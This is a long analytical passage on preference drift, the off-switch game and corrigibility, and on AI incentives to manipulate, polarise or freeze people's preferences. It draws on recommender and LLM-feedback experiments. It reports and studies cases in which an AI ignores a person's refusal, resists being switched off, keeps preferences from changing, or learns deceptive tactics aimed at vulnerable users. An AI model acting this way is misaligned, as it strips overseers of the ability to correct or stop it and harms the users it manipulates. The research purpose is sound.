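Alice may also know things about the world that Rob doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an AI that knows a person's preferences perfectly can still choose something the person knows would be disastrous, because the AI lacks a key fact. This would give Rob a reason to consult Alice even if her preferences never changed, although a capable AI may eventually know more of the facts than she does.

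An AI may ask a person what she wants and still not defer to her answer. In Neth's example, Rob is 90% sure that Alice will like an expensive hotel, and booking it is worth 40 on average. Suppose 2% of her answers are misleading, perhaps because Rob mishears her or because she is deceiving herself. Doing whatever she says is then worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer and then deciding for himself is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book the hotel whichever answer he heard. Drift therefore keeps giving an AI that always values information reasons to listen, but it gives the AI a reason to obey only when the person's answer is reliable enough to outweigh the AI's own estimate.

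### When being switched off costs more than the answer is worth

When Alice turns down a proposal in the off-switch game, she loses only that action. A real off switch might also end all of Rob's later help.

Suppose Alice can refuse the move to the quiet hotel only by switching Rob off for good, and that she does so whenever θ is negative, without thinking about the future. After 90 periods without news, at m = 1, asking gains 0.083 but carries a 16% chance of shutdown. Asking is worthwhile only if Rob's future help is worth less than about 0.53, roughly half the value of one good booking. Almost any useful assistant's future help would be worth more than that, so Rob would go ahead without asking.

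A rational Alice would take the loss of Rob's help into account. If his help was worth 1 to her, she would switch him off only when θ was below −1. Deferring to her would then never make her worse off, but the gain from it would drop to about 0.0085. The remaining danger is that Rob thinks she undervalues his help, or expects to make better use of the future than she would.

Designers can reduce this problem by letting people refuse a single action or pause the AI, much as a "wait" button fixed it in the 100-round version of the game. Drift makes a pause safer in one respect, because the AI has more reason to ask what people want when it restarts. If Alice restarts Rob after 90 periods and he knows how long he was off, he will be about as uncertain about her preferences as if he had been on but unable to see her.

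### Corrections the AI cannot use

If Rob's target is what Alice wanted on the first day, he may learn almost nothing from her answer today. Suppose the quiet hotel is worth 1 by her original preferences, and Rob thinks there is an even chance that she would approve it now. Asking is then worth 0.5, and booking at once is worth 1. To Rob, her refusal would be like a random failure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider an off switch that people press without regard to an action's value. They compare it to a lightning strike and show that an AI has no reason to leave such a switch enabled.

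Reward lock-in therefore removes the AI's reason to defer. A designer who wants lasting deference has to choose a target that keeps changing, or give people a right to overrule the AI that doesn't depend on what the AI can learn from them.

An AI with the right target can still be too confident for a person to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show this with a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure. The next block has to go at the side for the shape the person wants, but it could go at the side or on top for the other shape the robot considers. The robot assumes that she places blocks as if she were working alone, so when she puts one at the side, it only doubles the odds it gives to the shape she wants. If it starts more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, doubling isn't enough, and it finishes the wrong shape whatever she does.

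Allowing for preference drift would help here. Suppose a robot is 95% sure of the wrong goal, and assumes a 2% chance each period that the person switches from one goal to the other. If it doesn't observe her for 25 periods, its confidence falls below two-thirds and she can correct it again.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a faster remedy, in which the robot treats her actions as deliberate messages. It can then infer which shape she would be trying to signal by placing a block at the side, so she doesn't have to wait for its confidence to fade. Other researchers have worried that such a robot will misread people who aren't trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that the robot is still more responsive to what people do, which gives them more control over the result.

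### People who change their minds often

An AI may also learn to distrust someone who keeps reversing herself. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the value of deferring for any belief about an action's value and any pattern of human error. Let p be the chance that the action is good, g its average gain if it is good and l its average loss if it is bad. It follows from their result that the AI should act without asking when

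p × (chance she blocks a good action) × g > (1 − p) × (chance she blocks a bad action) × l.

An AI is sometimes right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But the same reasoning can also favour ignoring a competent adult. In Neth's hotel case, the AI, Rob, stops deferring to Alice once more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading.

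If Rob hasn't seen Alice choose recently, drift in her preferences makes him willing to defer to her even when more of her answers are misleading. In the random-step model with m = 1, if he has watched her every period, he defers only when fewer than about 0.01% of her answers are misleading. After 90 periods without seeing her choose, he defers when up to about 7% are. For the close decision at m = 0.1, the limit is about 32% even if he has watched her every period.

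Whether Rob should defer to a refusal therefore depends on how recently he has observed Alice. Suppose 5% of Alice's answers are misleading, and she refuses a move that Rob expected to be worth 1. If he has been watching her, there is only a 2% chance that she prefers the central hotel, and he would expect to do better by ignoring her. After the long gap, the chance is 78%, and he should do as she says.

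If Rob assumes that her preferences are fixed, he has to treat every lasting reversal as an error, and he will conclude that she is unreliable just when she has something new to tell him. If he allows for drift, he can use the timing of her choices to distinguish errors from changes in preference. Someone who says yes and no to the same hotel within an hour is probably giving noisy answers, while someone who liked it for five years and has refused it ever since has probably changed. He will still find it hard to make this distinction for a person whose preferences change every few days.

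### Does deference last as long as people are reasonable?

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, an essay on an alignment forum, argues that an AI which accepts correction only by updating its beliefs "stops being corrigible after some number of updates". A commenter disagreed, arguing that people need not worry about an AI ceasing to defer if it reasons well: "Bayesian updates never stop being corrigible." If the sun failed to rise in the east, even people who had been certain that it would would soon change their minds.

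On this account, equally strong evidence against a belief can always cancel the evidence for it, and often much weaker evidence is enough. If the AI had put the odds at a billion to one against people wanting to shut it down, and they now want to, it should suspect that it has missed a possibility, such as that what people value may have changed. It should then look for an explanation that fits both the old evidence and the new. The commenter thinks the AI would stop deferring only if people did something clearly untrustworthy, such as expecting "the right to keep changing our mind indefinitely".

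An AI that expects preferences to drift has no reason to lose trust in someone who forms a new preference every few years, even though that exception seems to cover anyone whose preferences drift for life. The argument therefore supports lasting openness to changes of preference, provided that the AI treats such changes as possible.

It offers less protection than it may seem to. The AI judges which demands are reasonable, so it could stop trusting a person whose good reasons it doesn't understand. Evidence also takes time to build up, while an off switch has to work the first time someone presses it. If 5% of Alice's refusals are mistaken and the mistakes are independent, she would have to refuse about seven times to overcome odds of a billion to one. If Rob suspects a lasting bias, seven refusals may give him little more evidence than one.

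The commenter also accepts that the AI will eventually treat people as little more than a source of data, but expects that by then it will serve them at least as well as their corrections would. The essay's author, however, wants corrigibility to keep the AI correctable even if its designers have made mistakes. Changing preferences don't ensure this, because they don't fix a faulty way of learning from people.

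### Keeping options open

Someone who doesn't know what she will want later has a reason not to close off possibilities now. This is a separate argument, and it doesn't depend on anyone giving orders.

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), the economist David Kreps studied people who first choose a menu and later choose an item from it. Suppose Alice must pick a restaurant today for a dinner next month, and thinks she is equally likely to want steak or curry by then.

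| Restaurant's menu | Value if she wants steak | Value if she wants curry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak only | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Curry only | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If she knew which she would want, a menu with both dishes would be worth no more to her than the better of the two short ones. Because she doesn't know, it is worth 4 more than either. Kreps defines a preference for flexibility as always finding a menu at least as good as any smaller menu taken from it. He gave conditions under which people who choose this way behave as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. Such a person values a menu M at

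V(M) = Σₛ p(s) × (value of the best item in M, given taste s),

where p(s) is the probability that she will have taste s.

Alice's choices between menus don't fully reveal this uncertainty. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, notes that standard models of this kind can't separate how strong a possible taste is from how likely the person thinks it is. A 25% chance of a craving worth 20 adds as much to a menu's value as a 50% chance of one worth 10. If Rob sees Alice pay extra for refundable rooms, he can't tell whether she expects to change her mind or thinks a change is unlikely but would matter a lot. Sadowski solves this by looking at how choices between menus vary with observable circumstances.

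Rob can have a reason to preserve Alice's options even when he has no reason to consult her now. Suppose he knows that θ is 1 today, and the trip is 90 periods away. Asking her now would add nothing, because she doesn't know how her preferences will change either. But holding cancellable rooms at both hotels and letting her choose on the day is worth about 0.07 more than committing to the quiet one. The same reasoning applies to a plan Neth takes from Russell, which would stop climate change but turn the sky permanently orange. Even if everyone approved of it today, an AI that expected people's preferences to change would have some reason to prefer a plan they could reverse.

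Keeping Alice's options open isn't the same as obeying her. Rob could hold both rooms until the last day and then choose between them using his own forecast of what Alice wants. The flexibility leaves her in control only if she makes the choice. Rob might also disobey her to keep her options open, for example by refusing to book a cheap non-refundable room she has asked for. He might even resist being switched off, on the grounds that she will have more options while he is running.

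Some people want fewer options. In the example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse her future orders for unhealthy food. She prefers the smaller menu, which Kreps's definition rules out. An assistant that only kept her options open would disregard this request and go on ordering burgers whenever she asked.

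## Why an AI may gain by making people more predictable

So far, Rob has treated the drift in Alice's preferences as outside his control. But he books her hotels, orders her dinners and talks to her most days, so he can probably affect what she comes to want. The argument from changing preferences holds only if he gains nothing by doing so.

### Russell's claim about clicks

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that an algorithm built to maximise clicks does best by changing people's preferences to make them more predictable, because it can then show them things they are likely to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on.

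A recommender system can get more clicks by making a user more predictable. Suppose a viewer wants politics on a random half of his evenings and sport on the rest, and clicks only if the top item in his feed matches. Whatever the system shows him, he clicks half the time. If the system changes him so that he wants politics nine evenings in ten, it can show him politics every evening and he will click 90% of the time. He may not enjoy the matching items any more than before, but the system guesses right more often.

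Russell offers little evidence that this is already happening. For the same claim, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* cites an opinion article he wrote for WIRED with Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg. The article attributes a rise in political radicalism to such algorithms and calls for digital clinical trials of their effects on society, according to *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019), a notice from CHAI, Russell's research centre.

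*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts Russell's reasoning for a sufficiently sophisticated system but doubts that it applied to the algorithms of the time. Making people more predictable is hard, so the gains would probably be lost in noise, and a system would gain more by matching content to people's existing preferences. The post adds that a system can make clicks more predictable without changing what anyone wants. Someone shown an unfamiliar channel may well click on its next few videos simply because he now knows it exists.

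Russell describes the danger differently in his list of open problems for assistance games, where he asks how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to make people's preferences "easier to satisfy". An AI could do this without making those preferences easier to predict, or make them easier to predict without making them easier to satisfy.

### Easier to predict, to satisfy or to learn from

A person is easy to predict if an AI can tell in advance what they will want or do. A viewer who never clicks is perfectly predictable, but a system that maximises clicks gains nothing from them.

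An AI can easily satisfy someone if the things she rates highly take little effort to provide. *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes* describes a hypothetical cooking AI that finds it can easily persuade its owner to order toast, and so never has to bake a cake again. *Optimisation in manipulating humans engineered fanatics vs yes men* argues more generally that an AI that had to satisfy human preferences, and could change them, would do best if people held whichever values it could most easily score highly on. Those values would depend on how the designers had scaled the different possibilities against one another, but a "yes-man", who agrees to anything the AI suggests, would suit it under many different scalings.

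A person is easy to learn from if her behaviour reveals what she wants. In an assistance game, she has a reason to teach the AI, so she may choose to become easier to learn from. Someone who approves of everything is easy to satisfy, but the AI learns nothing from his approval. A person whose tastes change every week, but who always states them clearly, is easy to learn from and hard to predict.

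An AI could gain from all three kinds of change. In the random-step model, suppose that Rob now chooses how strongly to favour quiet over a central location, on the same scale as θ, and that Alice's loss is the squared gap between what she wants and what she gets. Her average loss each period then equals the variance of Rob's error before he sees her choose, which settles at about 0.105 when q is 0.01 and r is 1. This example is also the reference's own.

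| What Rob changes about Alice | Change in the model | Total loss over 1,000 periods | Rob's variance at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 105 | 0.105 |
| He halts her drift, so she is easier to predict | q falls to 0 | 4.7 | 0.001 |
| He gets her to choose more clearly, so she is easier to learn from | r falls to 0.01 | 16 | 0.016 |
| He makes her less particular, so she is easier to satisfy | Each gap costs her a tenth as much | 10.5 | 0.105 |

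Making Alice easier to learn from seems the least worrying of these. She might welcome it, although she could get used to wanting only what Rob understands. If Rob makes her less particular, his mistakes matter less, but he stays as unsure as before. He can finish learning what she wants only if he stops her preferences from drifting.

### The gain from halting drift

If Alice stops drifting, nothing Rob learns about her goes out of date. His variance starts at 0.105, whose reciprocal is about 9.5, and each observation adds 1 to that reciprocal. His total loss over 1,000 periods is then

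1/9.5 + 1/10.5 + 1/11.5 + … + 1/1008.5 ≈ 4.7.

Halting the drift at the start therefore saves about 100, roughly what Rob would otherwise lose through his errors over 950 periods. He comes out ahead whenever halting it makes him lose less than that.

It also removes his reason to defer. In the earlier choice between two hotels, with Rob's estimate at 0.1, deferring to Alice was worth 0.085. After 1,000 periods without drift, it would be worth less than 0.0001.

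Rob could do this without drugs or propaganda, by booking the same kind of hotel until Alice grew attached to it, or by leaving out news of places that might tempt her. If he could slow her drift but not stop it, cutting q to 0.001, his variance would settle at 0.032 instead of 0.105. He would still gain if the effort reduced his payoff by less than about 0.07 a period.

Giving Rob a fixed target doesn't necessarily remove his incentive to keep Alice's preferences from changing. Suppose he has to satisfy the preferences she had on the first day, knows nothing about them at first, and makes each booking just after seeing her choose. If her preferences drift, he can learn less and less about the original ones from her later choices, and his losses over 1,000 periods come to about 97. If he keeps her preferences the same, every choice remains good evidence, and his losses come to about 7.5.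 He gains by preventing change as long as he has something left to learn about her first-day preferences.

All of these results depend on Rob's objective including only the gap between what Alice wants and what she gets, not her freedom to change. Suppose instead that this freedom is worth v to her each period and that Rob's objective includes it, while his uncertainty and his ability to influence her stay the same. Halting the drift still gains 100, but it now also loses 1,000v, so it is no longer worthwhile once v is more than about 0.1.

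A defender of assistance games could blame the example rather than the approach. Alice presumably doesn't want anyone to secretly keep her tastes from changing. That is a preference too, and an AI that served all her preferences would take it into account.

This is a fair reply, but designers need a model that can express such a preference, which the DR-MDP can't do directly. Rob would also have to learn how much she minds, although she can't object to influence she hasn't noticed. And if he can change her other preferences, he may be able to change this one.

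### Influence incentives

Carroll and colleagues give a definition of incentives to influence a person that applies to any objective. They compare an AI's behaviour with an inaction policy, under which it does nothing at every step. The person's *natural evolution* is the set of ways her reward function could develop under that policy, with the probability of each. A policy influences her if it changes any of these probabilities. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is best for that objective influences her.

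An AI has an incentive to influence a person only if all of its best policies change how her preferences would naturally evolve. Keeping her preferences fixed counts as influence if they would otherwise have drifted, so the AI has this incentive whenever it can stop the drift without giving up too much reward.

The definition is also broader than Russell's claim that the algorithm changes people in order to get more clicks. An influence incentive exists even if the change is only a side effect, as long as every best policy has that effect. The effect may also be good, such as a tutoring system making a pupil curious, so an influence incentive doesn't prove that anyone will be harmed. It can also be hard to say what counts as doing nothing for an assistant that someone already relies on.

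Carroll and colleagues then prove a theorem about when such an incentive must arise. It covers the real-time objective, which scores each step by the person's preferences at that moment, in a simplified kind of DR-MDP:

- The person has two possible reward functions and starts with the first.
- Nothing happens at random, and there are finitely many states and actions.
- She acquires the second reward function only if the AI takes a particular action, in a situation that it can reach.
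- Once she has changed, she can't change back.

An AI may be able to earn a higher average reward per step in the long run after changing a person than it could by never changing her. If so, every optimal policy changes her, provided the horizon (the number of future steps whose reward the AI counts) is long enough.

An AI may gain by changing a person's preferences because the loss from changing them occurs once, while the gain continues. Suppose Alice likes small family hotels, and the best Rob can find are worth 5 a night to her. He could persuade her to prefer chain hotels, which would then be worth 6 a night, but his campaign would cause a total loss of 30. The gain would exceed that loss if more than 30 nights remained afterwards. Even a gain of 0.01 a night would exceed it after 3,000 nights.

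The theorem supports Russell's worry about making people easier to satisfy more directly than his claim about making them predictable. The person in the theorem never drifts, so the AI has no drift to halt. It gains only because she gives higher scores after the change. Rob's reason to halt Alice's drift has the same structure, since he accepts a loss once and then loses less in every later period, but his case doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

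As in the conspiracy example, a 6 from the later Alice may not be worth more than a 5 from the present Alice. The theorem describes only what the real-time objective rewards, which may not be good for her.

### Learning and steering

Research on *performative prediction* deals more directly with predictability. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the framework for machine learning systems whose predictions affect what they predict. Some of these predictions help to make themselves true, as when a service predicts that someone will like a video and displays it prominently, which leads him to watch it. Others make themselves false, as when a forecast of light traffic leads more people to drive.

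Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, show that a system then has two ways to predict well. Let E(now) be a new model's average error on people as they behave today, and E(after) its error on people as they behave once the model is in use. Then

E(after) = E(now) + [E(after) − E(now)].

The equation is true by definition, but it separates two things a designer might reduce. Learning lowers the first term by fitting the model to people as they are, while steering lowers the term in brackets by moving people towards behaviour the model predicts better.

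Suppose viewers choose comedies on 60% of evenings and dramas on the rest, at random. A model that always predicts comedy is wrong 40% of the time. If the service uses this prediction to put comedies at the top of the screen, and viewers then choose them on 80% of evenings, the model is wrong 20% of the time. Steering viewers has halved the error, although the model has no more information about what they originally wanted.

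A system can also steer people without searching for ways to do it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model *performatively stable* if no other model would better predict the behaviour that the first model produces. The comedy model is stable because no fixed prediction does better once viewers choose comedies 80% of the time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data never contradict them. Companies often retrain their models on recent data. Repeated retraining leads to a stable model under certain conditions, one of which is that people don't react too strongly to the predictions.

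A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest error once its own effects are counted. A system that searches for this model compares the ways people might turn out, and gains by choosing the one in which they are easiest to predict. Retraining alone involves no such comparison, although it may still change people.

### When a forecast affects its own outcome

An AI rewarded only for accurate forecasts is the purest case of an incentive to make people predictable, because it gains nothing from satisfying them. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study this case. A scoring rule rewards a forecaster according to the probabilities she gave and what then happened. It is strictly proper if, when the forecast can't affect the outcome, she expects the highest score only by reporting what she really believes.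 One example is the quadratic rule:

score = 2 × (probability given to what happened) − (sum of the squares of all the probabilities given).

Suppose Rob tells Alice how likely she is to choose the quiet hotel, and hearing this affects her choice. If he says 50%, she stays undecided and chooses it half the time. If he says 90%, she begins to think of herself as someone who likes quiet hotels, and chooses it 90% of the time. Either forecast is honest, because it comes true once he makes it.

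| Rob's forecast | Score if she chooses quiet | Score if she chooses central | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.82 |

Rob gets a better score by saying 90%, because a more certain outcome is easier to forecast. He doesn't have to lie, and the score doesn't depend on Alice's interests.

Oesterheld and colleagues describe an AI at a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, in which many customers withdraw their money at once. Readers react to the forecast, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. Under the quadratic scoring rule, 60% scores 0.52 on average, while 10% and 90% both score 0.82. An honest AI trying to maximize its score would therefore avoid 60%, but would be indifferent between 10% and 90%, even though a run is unlikely after the first and likely after the second.

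The AI would score even higher by exaggerating. Under the formula Oesterheld and colleagues give for the readers' reaction, announcing that a run is certain makes it 94.6% likely and scores 0.892, the highest score of any forecast. The rule therefore rewards the AI both for causing the run and for overstating its probability.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper rule, not just the quadratic one, the best report can be dishonest, even when exactly one honest forecast is available. With only two possible outcomes and a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect them, designers can make the dishonesty as small as they like, but the rules that achieve this penalize the same error far more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the dishonesty arbitrarily small.

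Even a rule that ensured honesty would leave the forecaster with a preference for extremes. Under any strictly proper rule, the graph of an honest forecaster's average score against her forecast is strictly convex, curving upwards like a bowl or one side of a bowl. So if each of three different forecasts would prove accurate if made, the middle one has a lower average score than at least one of the other two.

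### Recommendations that change tastes or keep them still

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, show how little an AI may need to learn when it can change people instead. In their model, a person's taste and each item are arrows of length 1, whose directions represent features such as genre. Her affinity for an item is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. After each recommendation, her taste moves towards the item if she liked it and away from it if she didn't:

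new taste = old taste + η × affinity × item, rescaled to length 1,

where η is how impressionable she is.

If the system keeps recommending one item to someone whose affinity for it starts at a₀, her affinity after t recommendations satisfies

1/aₜ² − 1 = (1 + η)^(−2t) × (1/a₀² − 1).

Suppose η is 0.1 and her affinity starts at 0.2. It reaches 0.47 after ten recommendations, 0.81 after twenty and 0.999 after fifty. A system that maximises affinity only has to find something she likes a little and keep showing it. The system's total shortfall from a perfect score stays below a fixed limit, however long this continues.

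Dean and Morgenstern conclude that these dynamics favor systems that learn very little about people's preferences and instead change them. They call one result "mode collapse". If each person sees only the available item closest to their taste, people who began with slightly different tastes end up with the same taste.

They then score the system by how closely the person's current taste matches her original one, instead of by affinity. Repeating the item closest to her taste now does badly unless the match is exact, because it gradually pulls her taste away from where it started. Choosing at random between several items can work much better. If a listener's taste lies midway between two related styles of music, playing only one would make her a fan of that style, but a random mixture pulls her both ways and leaves her taste roughly where it was.

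Dean and Morgenstern prove that a suitable mixture keeps her taste close to the original with high probability, and that the total shortfall then grows only with the logarithm of time. They assume that she becomes less impressionable over time, and that the range of items is rich enough for their pulls to balance at her original taste. The method also requires her original taste as an input. They show that the system can, in principle, infer it from her reactions if the items it recommends are varied enough, but they leave a method for noisy reactions to future work.

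In this model, though, tastes change only in response to recommendations. Dean and Morgenstern note that real preferences may also change through people's own internal processes. An objective that rewards Rob for keeping Alice at her original taste can protect her from manipulation. But if her taste would have drifted without him, the objective also gives him a reason to stop the drift, which would produce reward lock-in.

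### When influence does not pay

Influencing someone's preferences is not always worthwhile for an AI. Carroll and colleagues point out that the AI gives up other rewards while it does so, and on a short horizon it may not have time to recover them. In Rob's case, halting the drift doesn't reduce his loss over a single period, because his first loss is the same either way. It reduces his total loss by about 0.3 over 10 periods and about 8 over 100. If the work of halting the drift adds a loss of 20, he will do it on a horizon of 1,000 periods but not on one of 100.

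But short horizons don't always remove the incentive. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks immediately but makes people distrust later recommendations. A system that maximizes clicks only at the next step will use clickbait, while one that maximizes them over a longer period may not.

Better learning reduces what an AI can gain by halting drift. If Rob observes Alice so precisely that r is 0.01 from the start, he loses only about 16 over 1,000 periods, so halting her drift can't save him more than that. If he can also forecast nine-tenths of the fresh variance, halting her drift can't save him more than about 4. But a more capable AI would probably also find people easier to influence, and nobody knows whether the gain or the effort required would fall faster.

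An AI can gain from steering people only if it can influence them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define a firm's *performative power* as the largest average change it can cause in people's data by choosing among its possible actions. Under suitable conditions, this power limits how much a firm can gain by steering, and a firm with none can only adapt to people as they are. In a simple economic model, two firms offering interchangeable services have no performative power, a monopoly has the most, and personalising predictions increases this power. An assistant that has years of Alice's records and is hard for her to replace would be closer to the monopoly.

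The incentive to make people more predictable also depends on how developers train the system. Oesterheld and colleagues show that it disappears if training repeatedly treats people's response to the last forecast as fixed and adjusts the next forecast to fit it. The forecasts can still settle on a self-fulfilling value, but the starting point and the details of training determine which one, rather than a search for the most predictable outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of performative prediction, lists later work that uses competition between forecasters to remove the same incentive.

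An AI with no incentive to influence people may still change them. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* that recommender systems often make users more predictable unintentionally. Popular items get recommended more, which makes them more popular, and people come to like what they see often. They write that this makes it impossible to know whether a system is serving its users very well or has changed their preferences to suit what it offers.

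## What experiments show about systems that change people's preferences

An AI that would benefit from influencing people may still never learn to do it, because its training may not connect its current actions with people's later behavior. Researchers have studied this mainly with simulated people, whose preferences they can set and observe exactly. With real people, they have mostly measured how much AI systems can shift beliefs, opinions and choices.

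### A prediction task with a way to cheat

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built tests so simple that a learner able to find an incentive would almost certainly act on it. In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers, A and B, at every step. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0 if the learner ignores its effect on later numbers. But predicting more than 0.5 for A makes the next B exactly zero, and so perfectly predictable.

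The learner's loss is its squared error, so predicting 0.5 for A instead of 0 immediately adds 0.25 to the expected loss. If A and B normally each have a variance of 1, a learner that predicts 0 for A loses 2 per step on average, while one that always predicts just over 0.5 for A loses about 1.25. A learner fails the test if it uses the second strategy.

Learners trained in the standard way passed, because they adjust their predictions after each step to reduce the error they just made, and the later benefit doesn't affect that adjustment. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. These learners often failed, because one that happens to predict more than 0.5 for A makes smaller errors later and gets copied. Larger populations and more frequent copying made failure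 more common, although the learners' objective had not changed.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns 0.5 more now but lowers the next step's reward by 1. The researchers trained the agent to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should always defect. Population-based training again often produced agents that gave up immediate reward for later gains.

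Even Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, went wrong in three of five runs without any population. Those agents cooperated 80–90% of the time. An agent usually repeats its last move, so it tends to cooperate just after cooperating, when rewards are higher, and it therefore overestimates the value of cooperating. A short horizon can remove an influence incentive in theory, but these agents behaved as if their horizon were longer.

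Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate instances of the environment. When a learner changes one instance, another learner gets the later benefit. This cut failures almost to the level of standard training. The main exception was a population of ten with copying at every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

### Simulated news readers

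Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news service. At each step a reader arrives, the system chooses which type of article to put at the top, and the reader clicks on something. Seeing a topic at the top always makes that type of reader more interested in it. Readers also use the service more if they like the top article and less if they don't.

With population-based training, the system took less time to learn to predict clicks, and readers' interests changed faster and more. The audience also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps it usually consisted of a single type of reader. A service can therefore become better at predicting its readers by losing other types of reader, without changing what anyone wants.

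The extra influence appeared only among systems that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. Below that level, population-based training caused less change than standard training. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners can respond to the incentive. If so, a developer who tested a weak system and found no sign of steering would learn little about a stronger one. The 60% figure is specific to this simulation.

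Context swapping did not work here, despite its success in the simpler tests.

### Moving users to where they choose less randomly

Russell's claim is that a system gains by making people more predictable. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, a paper Russell co-wrote, simulated a case in which this is true. Each user's preferences are a direction on a circle, and so is each item. The closer the two directions, the more engagement the user gets from the item. The probability that a user picks an item is proportional to

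(the item's share of what the system shows) × e^(β × match),

where a higher β means less random choices. The researchers made β depend on the user's preferences, with one peak of 1 and another of 4.

Suppose the system shows a user equal amounts of two items, one that matches her tastes perfectly (1) and one that is unrelated to them (0). She picks the matching item 73% of the time if β is 1 and 98% of the time if β is 4, so the system earns more from the same selection when β is higher. Users also gradually adopt preferences that they expect the system to satisfy, which gives the system a way to change what they prefer.

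Carroll and colleagues compared a recommender system that maximises immediate engagement with one that maximises engagement over a long horizon. They scored users' choices against three sets of preferences: those users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The random recommendations were a stand-in for how preferences would change naturally.

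| Preferences used for scoring | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those of the moment (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon system earned 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by driving users into one small region of the circle. What they then chose had roughly no value by their initial preferences. The short-sighted system pulled users in the same direction, but less strongly. Under random recommendations, users drifted in the opposite direction.

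The penalty makes the system maximise the total of all three scores instead of engagement alone, so the rise in the total is unsurprising. The drop in engagement is more informative. The penalised system scored 30% lower on engagement than the unpenalised long-horizon system but only 0.43 lower than the short-sighted one, and it stayed much closer to what users originally wanted.

A real service can't observe its users' preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from what users saw and chose. A system trained with the penalty on this model's simulated users scored 15.52 by their true preferences, almost as high as before. The model overestimated the score of an unpenalised system trained the same way, at 7.17 instead of 3.36, but still ranked the systems in the right order. However, the method assumes that designers know how people's choices follow from their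 preferences.

### Polarising users before satisfying them

A system might also make its recommendations worse for a while to do better later. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested this with a system that recommends 30 political articles, one at a time, from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user begins by clicking on 40% of the left-wing articles he sees and 10% of the others. Each right-wing article he sees makes him more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to a limit of 75%. This rule is a much simplified version of a finding from social media research, in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

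The system, trained with Q-learning, showed left-wing users mostly centrist and left-wing articles for about the first quarter of the session, which revealed their politics. It then switched to right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked on them. In the second half it showed them mostly left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users.

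Rough arithmetic shows how this can increase clicks. If the system showed the strongly left-wing user only left-wing articles, he would click on 12 of the 30 on average. Suppose that eight right-wing articles were enough to raise his click rate on left-wing articles to 75%. If the system showed him those eight and then 22 left-wing articles, it would get about 17 clicks in total. He would also become easier to predict, because the best guess about a left-wing article would change from no click, which is right 60% of the time, to a click, which is right 75% of the time.

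The rule did not polarise centrists, and the system gave them what they liked. This is good evidence that the system was exploiting the rule's polarising effect on other users rather than following a fixed routine. It also used the same strategy on types of user that were absent from its training.

However, the strategy of polarising users earned little extra reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained system with a simple alternative that recommends the first ten articles at random, then keeps choosing whichever source has done best. This alternative earned about as much, although its random phase would also polarise some users by chance. The trained system still learned the polarising strategy each time they retrained it.

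The main limit of all these simulations is that the researchers built the incentive into them. Krueger and colleagues' simulated readers were designed to become more interested in whatever they saw, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose their set-up so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate. The results show that systems trained with common methods can discover and use a way of changing people if one exists, but not whether real people change in these ways, or by how much.

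### Language models trained on approval

Language models can influence people through ordinary conversation, so researchers don't have to define a short list of ways to do it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models to win approval from simulated users in realistic settings. The models reliably learned manipulative or deceptive tactics. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving well with everyone else.

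Here too, the researchers decided which users would reward manipulation. The models gained users' approval, which users can give without their preferences changing. But the experiment does suggest that a developer who checked only average behaviour could easily miss a model that manipulates one user in fifty.

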